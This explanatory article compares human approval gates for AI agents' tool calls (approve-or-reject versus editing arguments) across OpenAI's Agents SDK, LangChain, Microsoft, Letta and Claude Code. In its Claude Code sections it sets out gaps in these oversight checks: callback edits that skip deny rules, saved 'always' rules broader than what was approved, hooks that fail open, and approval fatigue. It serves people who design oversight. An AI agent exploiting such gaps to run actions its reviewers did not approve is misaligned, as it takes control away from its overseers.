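# Whether people who review an AI agent's tool calls should be able to edit the arguments or only approve and reject

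## How human approval of a tool call works

Human approval of tool calls is a safeguard in software that runs AI agents. An agent is a language model that can use tools, which are pieces of software that send emails, run commands, query databases or move money. When the model proposes a risky use of a tool, the software pauses until a person gives permission. In some products that person can first change the details of the action, such as by correcting an address, while in others they can only approve or reject it. People who build agent software disagree about which design is better.

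Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's own model, Claude, to classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Only 0.8%, or roughly 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible; Anthropic's example is an email to a customer. The 73% covers any kind of human involvement, so it does not show how often a person approves a call before it runs. Anthropic also could not see reviews that took place further along in its customers' own systems.

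### The tool call

A language model produces text, so it cannot send an email by itself. It can write a structured request, called a tool call, for other software to send one. The software that receives the model's tool calls, runs them and returns the results is called the harness. A developer gives the harness a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema. The schema formally specifies the details the tool accepts, which are called its arguments.

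OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, divides the exchange into five steps:

1. The application sends the model a request along with the tools it may call.
2. The model returns a tool call.
3. The application runs the matching code.
4. The application sends the result back to the model.
5. The model returns a final answer or more tool calls.

If there are more tool calls, the cycle starts again. This is called the agent loop, and it may repeat many times during a long task.

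Suppose a salesperson asks an agent to send a price quote to a customer named Maria Lopes. The address book also holds a Maria Lopez, who buys for a different company. The model writes this:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_7f3a",
  "name": "send_email",
  "arguments": {
    "to": "maria.lopez@example.com",
    "subject": "Your quote",
    "body": "Hi Maria, we can offer 40 units at $212 each until Friday."
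  }
}
```

The layout follows OpenAI's, except that OpenAI packs the arguments into a single string. The `name` field identifies the tool, and the `arguments` are the recipient, the subject and the body. The `call_id` labels this one call. A model can write several calls at once, so each result has to carry its call's label for the model to match the two.

The mistake is one letter in the `to` field. Schema validation, the usual automatic check, will miss it because it confirms that a call has the fields and types the tool accepts. Here it would confirm that the recipient, subject and body are present and are text, which is true even with the wrong address. Catching the error takes someone who knows which Maria the salesperson meant.

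### The approval gate

Without a safeguard, the harness would send this email immediately. This is the default in the AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, according to its *Tool Approvals*. An approval gate is a point between the model's tool call and the code that would carry it out, where the harness waits for a person, the reviewer, to decide on the call.

The harness first checks the call against a policy, a set of rules about which calls need a decision. The simplest policy goes by the tool's name. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, the manual for the approval feature of an agent-building framework, includes a sample policy that lets the agent read data freely but pauses it before it writes a file. A policy can also look at the arguments. One example from the AI SDK refuses payments unless the user is an administrator, allows an administrator's payments of up to 1,000, and pauses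 larger ones for a person to decide. A company worried about stray quotes could pause every email to an outside address.

If the policy calls for a review, the harness saves its state and shows the reviewer the model's proposed call. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, applications should show users a tool's inputs before calling it, to avoid malicious or accidental data leaks. Sending a quote to the wrong buyer, for example, would be an accidental leak. The protocol also recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but leaves the design of the interface to developers.

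According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a developer can store a run paused for review and resume it later as the same run. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes a gate that can stay open for months or years without keeping the agent running.

Once the reviewer has decided, the harness either runs the tool or skips it. Then it adds the outcome to the transcript, the record of messages, tool calls and results that the model reads before its next step. Much of the argument about editing depends on this last stage, because the model receives only what the harness writes in the transcript. It has no access to the reviewer's screen, and it continues without anything the harness leaves out.

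### What the reviewer can decide

Four decisions cover most systems. The table applies each of them to the email, with the model's side of it as LangChain handles it.

| Decision | What happens to the email | What the model reads next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approve | It goes to Maria Lopez, the wrong person | The tool's ordinary result, such as "message sent" |
| Edit | The reviewer corrects the address, and the email goes to Maria Lopes | A note that a reviewer replaced the call, the arguments that ran instead, and the tool's result |
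| Reject | Nothing goes out | A refusal, with a standard instruction not to retry the same call unless the user asks |
| Reject with feedback | Nothing goes out yet | A refusal with the reviewer's reason, such as "Wrong Maria, use maria.lopes@example.com" |

At an approve-or-reject gate, the reviewer can run the call exactly as proposed or refuse it, but can't edit it. The gate may still accept feedback with a refusal. This is often just one optional text field in the software, but it matters a good deal to the reviewer because the model can use the feedback to write a corrected call. That requires another step by the model and another review.

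When a reviewer edits a tool call, they approve the edited version instead of the one the model wrote. LangChain gives the example of changing an email's recipient. The reviewer's interface sends back all the arguments, including the unchanged ones. In the mode LangChain recommends for new agents, the harness generally validates these arguments against the tool's schema, so an edit that drops a required field fails and the reviewer can fix it. The older mode, which is still the default, lets the reviewer change the tool as well as the arguments.

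If a reviewer changes an email's recipient from Maria Lopez to Maria Lopes, the model's message in the transcript still has Lopez's address, even though the email went to Lopes. LangChain sends the model an edit notice to explain the mismatch. Developers can reword the notice or switch it off.

LangChain has one more option, "respond", in which the person writes the tool's result by hand. It suits tools that exist to ask the user a question. LangChain warns developers against using it to refuse an action, because the model receives the person's words as a successful result. If a reviewer "responded" to the quote with "wrong address", the tool would appear to have worked in the transcript the model sees.

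### Who the reviewer is

The reviewer is often the person who gave the agent the task. The salesperson who asked for the quote, for example, knows the customer and can spot the wrong surname in the pending email. Coding agents usually work this way too. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, requires its user to approve each action by default. However, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and that this share passed 40% by the 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so at least some of them had switched from approving actions in advance to watching the agent and stepping in.

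In other settings the reviewer is an independent approver, who checks the work of someone else's agent. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, advises developers that some approval methods fit applications whose user is also the approver, and others fit slower workflows with separate reviewer roles. *Human-in-the-loop for AI tool calls*, from the workflow software maker n8n, describes a case in which one person chats with the agent while the approval request goes to a specific colleague in Slack. Cloudflare's sample code for expense claims provides for a reminder after four hours and escalation to a manager after 24. Cloudflare also has a version for sensitive operations that waits for several approvers and refuses a second approval from the same person. Researchers who test models can also be independent approvers. In Inspect, the testing software covered by UK AISI's *Tool Approval*, a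 human operator can approve some or all of the tool calls made by the model under test.

The two kinds of reviewer know different things. A finance manager who sees the quote may know that the price is too low but not that there are two Marias. Their edits also mean different things. A user who corrects the address is restating their own instruction, but an independent approver who corrects it has written part of the action they were supposed to check, so nobody has checked it independently unless someone else reviews the new version.

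OpenAI also allows for an automatic policy in the reviewer's place. The dispute over editing is mostly about people.

### The dispute over editing

The argument for editing concerns calls that are nearly right. In *HITL Editing*, a proposal to change a protocol that connects coding agents to code editors, Luminger (2026) complained that coding tools were stuck in a "binary accept/reject model" for file changes. The user has to reject the agent's proposal even when it is close, and may go several rounds before getting the desired result. Symbolica's *Maintain oversight and control in agentic applications* likewise recommends editing for an action that is almost right, and its example is also an email. To fix the quote to Maria, the reviewer would only have to change one letter and press a button.

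Besides saving time, editing the arguments lets the reviewer set the exact content of the call, provided the harness runs the edited version. Feedback gives the reviewer less control because the model has to write a new call. If the reviewer says to use the other address, the model may correct the recipient but also reword the offer, so the reviewer has to reread the whole email to check for other changes.

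Defenders of approve-or-reject gating can argue that it is simple, since the reviewer needs only two buttons. In the AI SDK, the approval message contains the request's identifier, a yes or no, and an optional reason, so the harness has no arguments from the reviewer to merge into the call. The AI SDK never replaces the approved input with a different value, and a developer can have the server sign each request with a secret key. The signature covers the tool's name, the call's identifier and the arguments, so changing any of them invalidates the approval. This provides binding, a guarantee that the call that runs is exactly the one the reviewer approved. Lecture slides from UT Austin present binding as a general requirement, with "approve deployment" as an example of an approval that is too vague because it should attach to the exact effect that the operator evaluated.

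A harness could still allow editing by binding the approval to the reviewer's edited version, but this would require more machinery and a more detailed record. Cloudflare's sample audit table accepts only two values for a decision, "approved" and "rejected", alongside the person's name, the time and a reason. If the reviewer could edit, an auditor would also want the call as the model wrote it, the call that ran, and the name of whoever made the change. Simplicity also matters to interface designers. Cloudscape, a design system for user interfaces, has an explicit approve or reject decision for a single consequential action, plus an extra confirmation if the action is irreversible.

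Developers can allow editing in some parts of a system and only approval or rejection in others. AWS offers one method in which the user answers yes or no and another in which the application receives the call and may modify its parameters. LangChain lets developers set the allowed decisions for each tool. In its sample policy, a reviewer may edit a file before the agent writes it but may only approve or reject a database command.

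Letting reviewers edit a tool call's arguments has three possible drawbacks. It may enlarge the attack surface, giving attackers more points at which to feed input to the system or alter what it does. It may confuse reviewers about which version of a call will run. It may also confuse the model, because its next step is based on a transcript in which the call that ran differs from the call it wrote.

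## Approve or reject only in OpenAI's Agents SDK

OpenAI's Agents SDK is a toolkit for building agents, with TypeScript and Python versions. It supplies the harness, so developers who build on it also get its approval gate, which lets a reviewer approve or reject a tool call. A reviewer who wants different arguments has to reject the call and hope the model writes a better one. This takes longer than editing the arguments but has some advantages.

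### How a run pauses and resumes

Developers turn on approval separately for each tool. In the TypeScript version, setting a tool's `needsApproval` option to true pauses every call to that tool. The option can also be a function that checks the arguments to determine whether the call needs approval. In OpenAI's sample code, canceling an order always requires approval, but sending an email requires it only if the subject line contains the word "spam".

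OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* guide for TypeScript describes the rest of the process:

1. The model writes a tool call. Before running it, the SDK checks whether the call needs approval and whether a decision is already on file. If it needs one and has none, the SDK records the call as pending and does not run it.
2. At the end of the model's turn, the run pauses. The application receives a list of "interruptions", one for each pending call, along with the state of the run.
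3. The application shows the calls to the reviewer and uses the `approve` or `reject` method on each.
4. The application restarts the run from the saved state. The SDK runs the approved calls and sends the model a rejection text for the others.

An agent can hand parts of its task to other agents, and their pending calls appear in the same list. The reviewer can decide on some calls and leave the rest. The run then resumes with those decisions and pauses again for the remaining calls.

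OpenAI's sample program prints the agent's name, the tool and the arguments, then asks for a yes or no. It treats any answer other than "y" or "yes" as a refusal, so pressing Enter by accident doesn't approve the call. OpenAI advises developers of agents that do cybersecurity work to show the reviewer "the exact proposed action" with only the context needed to judge it, and to block the action if the review times out.

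A saved run may wait days for a reviewer's decision, and the developer may change the tool in the meantime. The arguments would still be the ones the reviewer saw, but the new code might handle them differently. OpenAI's Python guide therefore suggests storing a version marker with the saved state, so that the application can send an old call to the matching version of the code.

### Sticky decisions and rejection messages

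An ordinary approval covers one call. In the Python version, it is tied to that call's ID, so the next call to the same tool needs a new decision. A reviewer can instead make what OpenAI calls a sticky decision, which approves or rejects calls to the same tool for the rest of the run. The SDK stores sticky decisions in the run's state, so they remain in effect when the application saves and reloads the run.

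A sticky approval applies to all later calls to the same tool, whatever their arguments. Suppose the salesperson from the earlier example approves a correct email to Maria Lopes and ticks a box to approve all further emails. If the agent then addresses the next quote to Maria Lopez, the email is sent without review. Sticky approval makes sense for a tool such as a weather lookup, where a wrong argument does little harm, but it defeats the purpose of reviewing emails one by one.

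If a reviewer wants the agent to correct a call, a sticky rejection would also block the corrected call, because both calls use the same tool. To get a second attempt, the reviewer has to reject only the current call.

The application can pass the reviewer's explanation to the model in a rejection message attached to a single refusal. If there is no message, the SDK uses the developer's general error text, or a default if the developer hasn't set one. Generic text can show the model that someone refused the call, but not whether the problem was the recipient, the price or something else.

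In the SDK, the salesperson's refusal could look like this:

```typescript
const first = await run(agent, "Send Maria Lopes her quote.");

first.state.reject(first.interruptions[0], {
  message: "Wrong Maria. Use maria.lopes@example.com."
});

const second = await run(agent, first.state);
// If the model tries again, second.interruptions
// holds the new email for review.
```

OpenAI added the custom rejection message some time after the approval flow. The TypeScript version got it around March 2026, according to NewReleases' *github openai/openai-agents-js v0.5.4*. A Python release around May 2026 included a fix to preserve rejection reasons from local approvals, also according to NewReleases. Rejecting with feedback is the SDK's only substitute for editing, and it works only if the model receives the feedback.

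### Whether a developer can replace the arguments

OpenAI's documentation describes no supported way to replace the arguments of a pending call. In its undated general guide to human review, the application approves or rejects the pending items and then resumes the run. The separate TypeScript and Python guides both describe one method for approving a call and one for rejecting it, and neither method accepts new arguments for the call.

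The saved state is ordinary data, so a developer could try to change the pending call inside it. OpenAI's *RunState*, the technical reference for that state, warns that changing it directly "can lead to unexpected behavior" and tells developers to use the approve and reject methods instead.

One developer tried a related trick, described in the OpenAI forum post *Editing function_call.arguments in Agents SDK Has No Effect*. Identifiers in the post's log date the experiment to about December 10, 2025. The developer gave an agent a tool that accepted a number and returned only the word "Generated", and the model called it with 100. The developer then changed 100 to 58 in the transcript and passed it to a second run. When asked which numbers it had generated, the model answered 100.

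The developer was rewriting the history of a call that had already run, not editing one that was awaiting approval. The Python version did not yet have the present approval flow. A project member, seratch (2025), proposed the code for it on December 24, modeled on the TypeScript design. The post is evidence only that changing an old call in the transcript may not make the model respond as if it had made the edited call.

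The log is consistent with at least two explanations. The altered call kept its original ID, so OpenAI's servers may have used their own stored copy of the call, which is close to what the developer suspected. The transcript also included the model's reasoning from before the call, which the developer could not read and which may still have contained the number 100. Removing the IDs and the reasoning item would have helped distinguish these explanations, but the post doesn't report such a test.

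The developer wanted to build a form that the model would open by calling a tool named something like `show_form`. The user would edit and submit the form, and the model would continue with the user's values. The developer asked whether to add a new message containing those values or whether there was a supported way to overwrite the original call. The post had no reply as of March 2026. Another developer described a similar difficulty in *Best practice for multi-step forms with mixed UI + chat input*. The model's tool call filled in part of a form and the user completed it, but the model did not always pick up what the user entered.

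An approve-or-reject system can still include a form if the form is a separate tool. The model could call `show_form` with a draft of the quote, and the tool could return the version the user submitted. The model would copy the user's values from that ordinary tool result into a `send_email` call, which would then pause for approval. This takes an extra model turn, but nobody has to alter an earlier call, and the transcript records what the user chose.

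### Counting the steps

For the misaddressed quote, the two designs compare as follows. The count starts when the salesperson first sees the email to Maria Lopez.

| Step | Reject with feedback | Edit decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The salesperson refuses the email and gives the right address | The salesperson corrects the address and approves |
| 2 | The model reads the refusal and writes a new call | The harness sends the email |
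| 3 | The harness pauses the new call | |
| 4 | The salesperson reads the new email and approves it | |
| 5 | The harness sends the email | |

Rejecting a call and then approving the corrected one takes two human decisions and another model turn, while editing takes one decision. The difference may be less than a minute for a salesperson at the screen, but it is much larger when the reviewer works elsewhere. If a manager takes four hours to answer each request, the corrected email goes out after eight hours, instead of the four it would take if the manager could edit it.

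The model may also get the correction wrong. If each new attempt has a probability *p* of being acceptable, independent of earlier attempts, the reviewer needs 1 + 1/*p* reviews on average, counting the original one. That is about 2.1 reviews when *p* is 0.9 and 3 when *p* is 0.5. Editing the arguments takes one review, assuming the reviewer makes no mistake.

However, the extra decisions arise only for calls that need correcting. For example, if an agent writes 100 emails, five have a fixable mistake, and *p* is 0.9, the reviewer makes about 106 decisions, compared with 100 in a system that allows editing. A developer might accept that for an agent that is usually right, but the same design would be very tedious with an agent that gets half its calls slightly wrong.

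### What the second round buys

The most direct benefit of allowing only approval or rejection is an accurate transcript. Any call that runs uses the arguments the model wrote, so the harness doesn't have to tell the model about an edit. Some models have repeated their original call after a reviewer edited it.

The model can also correct other arguments that depended on the mistake. Suppose the $212 price in the quote was agreed with Maria Lopez's company. A salesperson who edits only the address would send Maria Lopes another customer's price. If the salesperson replies "Wrong Maria", the model can look up the right customer and revise both the address and the price. It might not do so, but the salesperson sees the result before it goes out.

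Feedback is also easier than editing when the arguments are technical. Letta's *Human-in-the-loop (HITL) tools*, the documentation for another system for building agents, has an example about a database. A user asks the agent to delete all test data, and the model proposes this command:

```sql
DELETE FROM test_data
```

The reviewer denies it and writes, "Only delete records older than 30 days, not all test data". The model then proposes a narrower command, which pauses for approval in its turn:

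```sql
DELETE FROM test_data
WHERE created_at < NOW() - INTERVAL 30 DAY
```

To make this change by editing, the reviewer would have to write the condition in the database's query language. With feedback, they can state the rule in English and leave the syntax to the model, but they still need to understand the command well enough to check it. The rule also stays in the transcript, where the model can apply it to the next table it cleans up.

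Letta's example illustrates how the software works and doesn't measure how well models respond to feedback. Letta advises reviewers to give specific reasons, such as "Use read-only query first to verify the data before deletion" rather than "Don't do that", because the model uses the reason to work out its next attempt.

The second review can also catch the reviewer's own errors. If the salesperson mistypes the address while editing, the email goes straight to the wrong address. If they make the same typo in a rejection message, the model will probably copy it, but the address appears again in the new proposal, so they have another chance to notice it. This protection is weaker when the reviewer is tired of the task and approves the second version without reading it.

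These benefits depend on the kind of error. If the only mistake is one wrong letter in an address, the salesperson gains little from a second round beyond a cleaner transcript and another look at the address. But a second round may prevent another mistake that the salesperson hadn't noticed if the wrong address comes from a misunderstanding about the customer.

### The same choice in other systems

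Several other makers of agent software, including Microsoft, n8n and Letta, document a choice between approving and rejecting a call. Their documentation gives reasons for pausing risky calls, but none for preventing reviewers from editing them.

Microsoft's Agent Framework tutorial, *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals*, tells developers to pass `true` to approve a call or `false` to reject it. The method in *ToolApprovalRequestContent.cs* that creates the reviewer's response combines that value, an optional reason, and the tool call from the original request. It has no parameter for new arguments.

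*Agent User Approvals Content Types Design* (2025) explains how Microsoft's engineers arrived at this design. They wanted it to work when the agent runs on a remote server and the user is not immediately available. They rejected having the agent call a function in the user's application and wait for an answer, because the server could not suspend the agent and resume it later. They chose separate request and response messages instead.

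The engineers also considered passing the tool call to the application to run. This would have made editing easy, since the application could have changed the arguments before running the tool. They decided against it because the tool might be on a different machine and because they wanted to keep agents' internal logic private. Their chosen design lets users supply structured data, such as the contents of a form, but through a separate kind of request from an approval.

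The 2025 design had no field for the reviewer's reason. In its worked example, a user rejects one of two calls, and the model receives only a notice that the call was denied. Reviewers can use the optional reason in Microsoft's later code to say what was wrong, much as they can with OpenAI's custom message.

n8n runs an approved call with the input the AI specified. If the reviewer denies the call, n8n cancels it and informs the model. Its instructions mention no written reason from the reviewer, so they put more weight on preparing the model in advance. Developers should explain in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives, which tools need approval and how to respond to a denial. The model might suggest an alternative or ask the user for clarification. In the case of the misaddressed quote, it would have to ask which Maria the salesperson meant, adding a further exchange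 to the step count.

Letta also lets reviewers only approve or deny a tool call, but they can include guidance with a denial. Its stated reasons for approval gates are to prevent unintended actions, control costs, meet compliance rules and check quality. An edit could serve any of these purposes. A Letta agent cannot process other messages while a request is pending, so a slow second review after a denial holds up the whole conversation.

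Other toolkits vary this design slightly. OpenRouter's *Tool Approval & State Persistence* describes a toolkit in which users approve or reject each call to a sensitive tool. Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop* describes a yes-or-no prompt in which an approval can apply for the rest of a session. Developers can also require the user to type "confirm", which guards against careless approval but doesn't let the user correct a call that is nearly right.

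These systems are alike partly because their makers borrowed from existing designs. Microsoft's engineers listed OpenAI's guide among the designs they consulted, and OpenAI's Python version follows its TypeScript version. So the number of systems that leave out editing is weak evidence that each maker considered and rejected it.

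## Approving with changes in Claude Code

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user at the terminal can only approve or reject a shell command. A developer who builds an application on the same harness can let a reviewer change any argument, which OpenAI's Agents SDK doesn't support. Anyone who cites Claude Code as a precedent for editing therefore has to specify which part they mean.

| Where the change happens | Who can change the call | What they can change | What Claude learns |
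| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal prompt | Nobody | Nothing, though the user can add a comment | The comment |
| File comparison in VS Code | The user | The proposed text of the file | That the user modified it |
| Approval callback in the SDK | The developer's application, usually for a reviewer | Any argument | Nothing, as of May 2026 |
| Hooks | A program that someone set up in advance | Any argument | Only what the program adds as a note |

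Anthropic's guides call a tool call's arguments its "input". They describe these ways of changing it without giving the version that introduced each one, but the callback and the hooks could both change inputs by May 2026.

### The terminal prompt

In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or use the network. In Anthropic's example, it asks to run `npm test`, which runs a project's tests. The user can answer Yes or No, or choose one of two other options that also approve the command. One stops Claude Code from asking about later commands that match `npm test *`, and the other switches the session to auto mode, which asks the user far less often.

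The reviewer has no option to edit the command and run the edited version. The footer offers "Tab to amend", but pressing Tab on Yes or No only opens a comment field and leaves the command as Claude wrote it.

A comment on No works as rejection with feedback, and Claude keeps working. A No without a comment usually stops the agent's turn.

Adding a comment to Yes is riskier because Claude Code runs the action first and gives Claude the comment after the result. If a user approves a command that deletes a folder of logs and adds "but keep this week's", the command deletes the whole folder before Claude reads the comment. Someone who thinks "amend" means changing the command could easily make this mistake.

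Even adding a comment field gave users a new way to approve actions by accident, which supports the argument for simple prompts. Before version 2.1.235, pressing Shift+Tab inside the field on a file prompt discarded the comment and approved that kind of action for the rest of the session, including when the user was writing an objection.

### Editing files and plans

In Manual mode, Claude Code's extension for the code editor VS Code lets the user edit Claude's proposed changes to a file before accepting them. The extension shows the original file beside the proposed version, which the user can type in, and asks for permission. Anthropic says Claude then learns of the user's edits "so it doesn't assume the file matches its original proposal". The user can also accept or reject each change separately, and rejecting one restores the original text at that point.

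The notice gives Claude a chance to reread the file before its next edit. Claude's Edit tool takes the old text and the new text as arguments, so if Claude is wrong about what the file contains, the edit may not match anything. File changes are an unusually easy case for letting reviewers edit arguments, because Claude can recheck a file in a way it can't recheck an email, and a programmer can undo a bad change with version control.

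Users can also edit plans. In plan mode, Claude studies a project and proposes what to do before it changes any source files. Pressing Ctrl+G opens the plan in the user's text editor, and Claude proceeds from the edited version. Anthropic's *VS Code Extension (Beta)*, from September 2025, already listed the ability to edit a plan before accepting it. Claude writes the plan to a file before asking for approval, so the user edits a document rather than the arguments of a pending command. Still, editing a plan can prevent many bad tool calls at once. A user who deletes the step "drop the old customer table" doesn't have to catch the database command later.

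### The approval callback

The Claude Agent SDK lets developers run Claude Code's harness inside their own applications. The developer supplies a callback, a function that the harness calls when it needs a decision. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input* describes how this callback, named `canUseTool`, works:

1. Claude writes a tool call that no earlier rule or setting has approved or denied.
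2. The harness passes the tool's name and input to the callback, and waits as long as necessary.
3. The application shows the call to the reviewer.
4. The callback returns "allow", optionally with a changed input, or "deny" with a message.
5. The harness runs the tool, or sends Claude the message.

For the misaddressed quote to Maria Lopez, an application could handle all the reviewer's choices like this. The `askReviewer` function stands for the application's own screen:

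```typescript
canUseTool: async (toolName, input) => {
  const choice = await askReviewer(toolName, input);

  if (choice.type === "reject") {
    return { behavior: "deny", message: choice.reason };
  }
  if (choice.type === "edit") {
    return {
      behavior: "allow",
      updatedInput: { ...input, to: choice.newAddress }
    };
  }
  return { behavior: "allow" };
}
```

The last line works only in version 2.1.207 and later. Earlier versions of Claude Code treated an "allow" without an input as an error and denied the call, according to the November 2026 edition of Anthropic's guide. To approve a call unchanged, an application had to send back all of the call's arguments. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) mentions a test of version 2.1.205, the latest public version on July 17, 2026, so the change came after that date.

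Under the old rule, the harness ran whatever call the application returned, even when the reviewer had only clicked "yes". Anthropic's sample code returned the same object it had received, which was safe if that object never left the developer's server. But many applications send the call to a web page or a phone and wait for a reply. If the page shortened a long command to fit the screen and then returned the short version, the harness would run the short version. If two calls were pending and the page mixed them up, the reviewer would approve one set of arguments and another set would run. An attacker who controlled the page could swap the arguments on purpose. In each case the harness would receive a well-formed input and could not distinguish it from a deliberate edit.

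The AI SDK avoids this problem because its approval message carries no arguments. Claude Code now similarly lets developers omit the input from ordinary approvals, and the harness runs the call with the input Claude wrote. An application can then send arguments back only when the reviewer has edited them. Callbacks written before the change may still return the input every time.

Claude Code also uses a changed input to collect answers from users. When Claude asks a multiple-choice question through the `AskUserQuestion` tool, the application adds the user's answers to the tool's input and returns it. This is close to what the developer on OpenAI's forum wanted for a form. The application can also fill in fields that Claude left blank. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Code would reject answers that set the tool's undocumented `afkTimeoutMs` field. A reviewer who looked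 only at the question and its options would have had no reason to know the field existed.

### When a silent change misleads the model

In its May 2026 guide, Anthropic wrote that when a reviewer approves a tool call with changes, Claude sees the result but "isn't told you changed anything". The November 2026 edition still includes this option, and its short description doesn't mention telling Claude about the changes, which is only weak evidence that the behavior is the same. A developer who depends on this behavior can change one argument in a test run and check what Claude receives.

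Anthropic's example of a silent change involves `/tmp`, a folder for temporary files. Whenever the user approves a shell command, the callback replaces `/tmp` in the command with `/tmp/sandbox`, to keep Claude's files in one place. Say that Claude writes:

```bash
echo "draft" > /tmp/notes.txt
```

The command that runs is:

```bash
echo "draft" > /tmp/sandbox/notes.txt
```

The command succeeds, so as far as Claude can tell, the file is at `/tmp/notes.txt`. If Claude then tells the user where to find the notes, the user will look in the wrong folder.

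Claude may also fail to find the file. By default, Claude Code runs simple reading commands such as `cat` without asking for approval, so they never reach the callback. If Claude checks its work with `cat /tmp/notes.txt`, that command runs unchanged and finds nothing. Claude's file-reading tool would not find the file either, because the example changes only shell commands. Claude might reasonably conclude that the first command had failed and try it again.

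The replacement has faults that a reviewer could miss. The TypeScript version of the example changes only the first `/tmp` in a command, while the Python version changes them all. In TypeScript, a command to copy `/tmp/a.txt` to `/tmp/b.txt` would therefore read from the sandbox and write outside it. And if Claude uses the real path, `/tmp/sandbox/notes.txt`, in a later command, the callback changes it to `/tmp/sandbox/sandbox/notes.txt`.

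Anthropic offers these few lines as an illustration, and a developer who needs real confinement has better tools. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox that uses the operating system to restrict which folders and network addresses a command, and any program it starts, can reach. The sandbox doesn't depend on finding a folder's name in the command's text.

A silent change is harmless when Claude would do the same thing next whichever version had run. For example, cutting a command's time limit from ten minutes to two makes no difference if the command finishes in five seconds. Changing the folder could also be harmless if every tool consistently used the new one and Claude never had to tell anyone the location.

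The change misleads Claude when Claude's later steps depend on the argument. Claude's file-reading tool has a `limit` argument that sets how many lines to read. If an application lowers it to 200 without telling Claude, Claude may decide that a function on line 350 doesn't exist. In the price quote example, Claude would have no reason to doubt that it had emailed Maria Lopez. If asked to record the quote in the sales database, it would probably record it under the wrong customer, and the reviewer's correction would have fixed only the email.

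LangChain sends an edit notice in this situation. A Claude Code developer can build one with a hook that adds a note next to the tool's result. Anthropic advises wording such notes as statements of fact, because Claude may treat text that looks like an outside command as an attack and report it to the user instead of using it. "The user changed the recipient to maria.lopes@example.com before the email went out" would follow that advice.

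### Hooks and the order of checks

A hook is a program that Claude Code runs automatically at a set point in its work. Two kinds can change a tool call's input. A `PreToolUse` hook runs before every call, and a `PermissionRequest` hook runs when Claude Code is about to ask for permission. The user, an administrator or the maker of a plugin may control the hook. Usually nobody reviews the individual change, so a hook that rewrites calls is more like a company policy than a reviewer's edit.

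A `PreToolUse` hook can also change a call and then have Claude Code show the new version to the user for approval. The prompt labels where the hook came from, such as a settings file or a named plugin. This reverses the usual roles, since a program makes the edit and the person approves or rejects the result. The user's approval also applies to the arguments that will run.

If a hook crashes, Claude Code normally goes ahead with the original call. If the hook was meant to restrict every command to a test database, the crash would let a command through to the real one. Since version 2.1.295, developers have been able to set a hook to block the call if the hook fails.

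Claude Code users can write deny rules, which block matching calls, and ask rules, which require a prompt. Anthropic states that when a hook changes a call's input, Claude Code applies both kinds of rule to the new input. A hook therefore can't get around a deny rule by turning a permitted command into a forbidden one.

The callback is different because it comes at the end. Anthropic lists six steps for deciding on a tool call:

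1. Run the hooks.
2. Check the deny rules.
3. Check the ask rules, and send any matching call to the callback.
4. Apply the session's permission mode, such as Manual or auto.
5. Check the allow rules, which approve matching calls without a prompt.
6. Ask the callback about any call that is still undecided.

No check on the list runs after the callback returns a changed input. Anthropic's *SDK Permissions* (November 2025) listed the allow rules before the ask rules, but the callback was already the last check before the tool ran.

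Suppose a project has a deny rule against `git push`, which uploads code to a shared server. Claude proposes a `git commit`, which only saves the work locally, and the reviewer adds `&& git push` to upload it too. Claude Code would block the command if a hook had made that change, but the six steps include no such check for an edit made through the callback. Claude Code may have a further check that Anthropic doesn't list, but a developer shouldn't rely on one. The application can compare edited inputs with its own rules before it returns them.

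### What "approve and remember" saves

The callback also lets a reviewer approve a call and skip the prompt for similar calls in future. The harness sends the application a few suggested rules with each call. If the reviewer chooses "always", the application returns one of these rules and Claude Code applies it. The harness prepares the rules before the reviewer sees the call, so they describe the call as Claude wrote it, before any edits by the reviewer.

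That becomes a problem if the reviewer edits the call and chooses "always" at the same time. One of Anthropic's sample requests contains this command, which deletes a folder of downloaded code libraries:

```bash
rm -rf node_modules
```

The suggested rule allows exactly the same command. A cautious reviewer might narrow the command so that it deletes only the cache inside the folder:

```bash
rm -rf node_modules/.cache
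```

If the application returns the edited command together with the suggested rule, Claude Code runs the narrow version once but saves permission for the broad one. The next time Claude proposes deleting the whole folder, the command can run without a prompt. The narrow version, which the reviewer wanted, still needs approval because the saved rule doesn't match it.

Anthropic's sample code keeps the original input whenever the reviewer chooses "always", so it never returns an edited input with a saved rule. But the response format accepts both together, so other developers could combine them by accident. The simplest fix is to remove the "always" button once the reviewer starts editing.

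Nobody can edit the command at the terminal, so the saved rule can't conflict with an edit. But the rule may be broader than the command shown. In the earlier example, `npm test *` also covers test commands with extra options. The prompt shows the rule it will save, and Anthropic says that Claude Code offers to save a rule only if it can show everything the rule would allow. For shell commands, the rule lasts into future sessions in the same project, so a mistake can affect later tasks.

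### How closely people review

Both designs depend on reviewers paying attention. In 2025, Anthropic warned of "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop looking closely at what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97%.

Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence of how carefully people review commands. The testers did coding work in a practice environment, and partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the dangerous command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more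 prompts.

The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. They also had less to lose on a practice project than they would with their own files. Their error rate in real use could be higher or lower. The low stakes are less likely to explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because testers had little at stake throughout the session.

An edit button would not have helped the other 910 testers, because reviewers have to notice that a call is wrong before they can correct it. These testers approved a command much worse than a misspelled address. Editing saves work for reviewers who are paying attention, but there is no evidence here that it makes reviewers more attentive.

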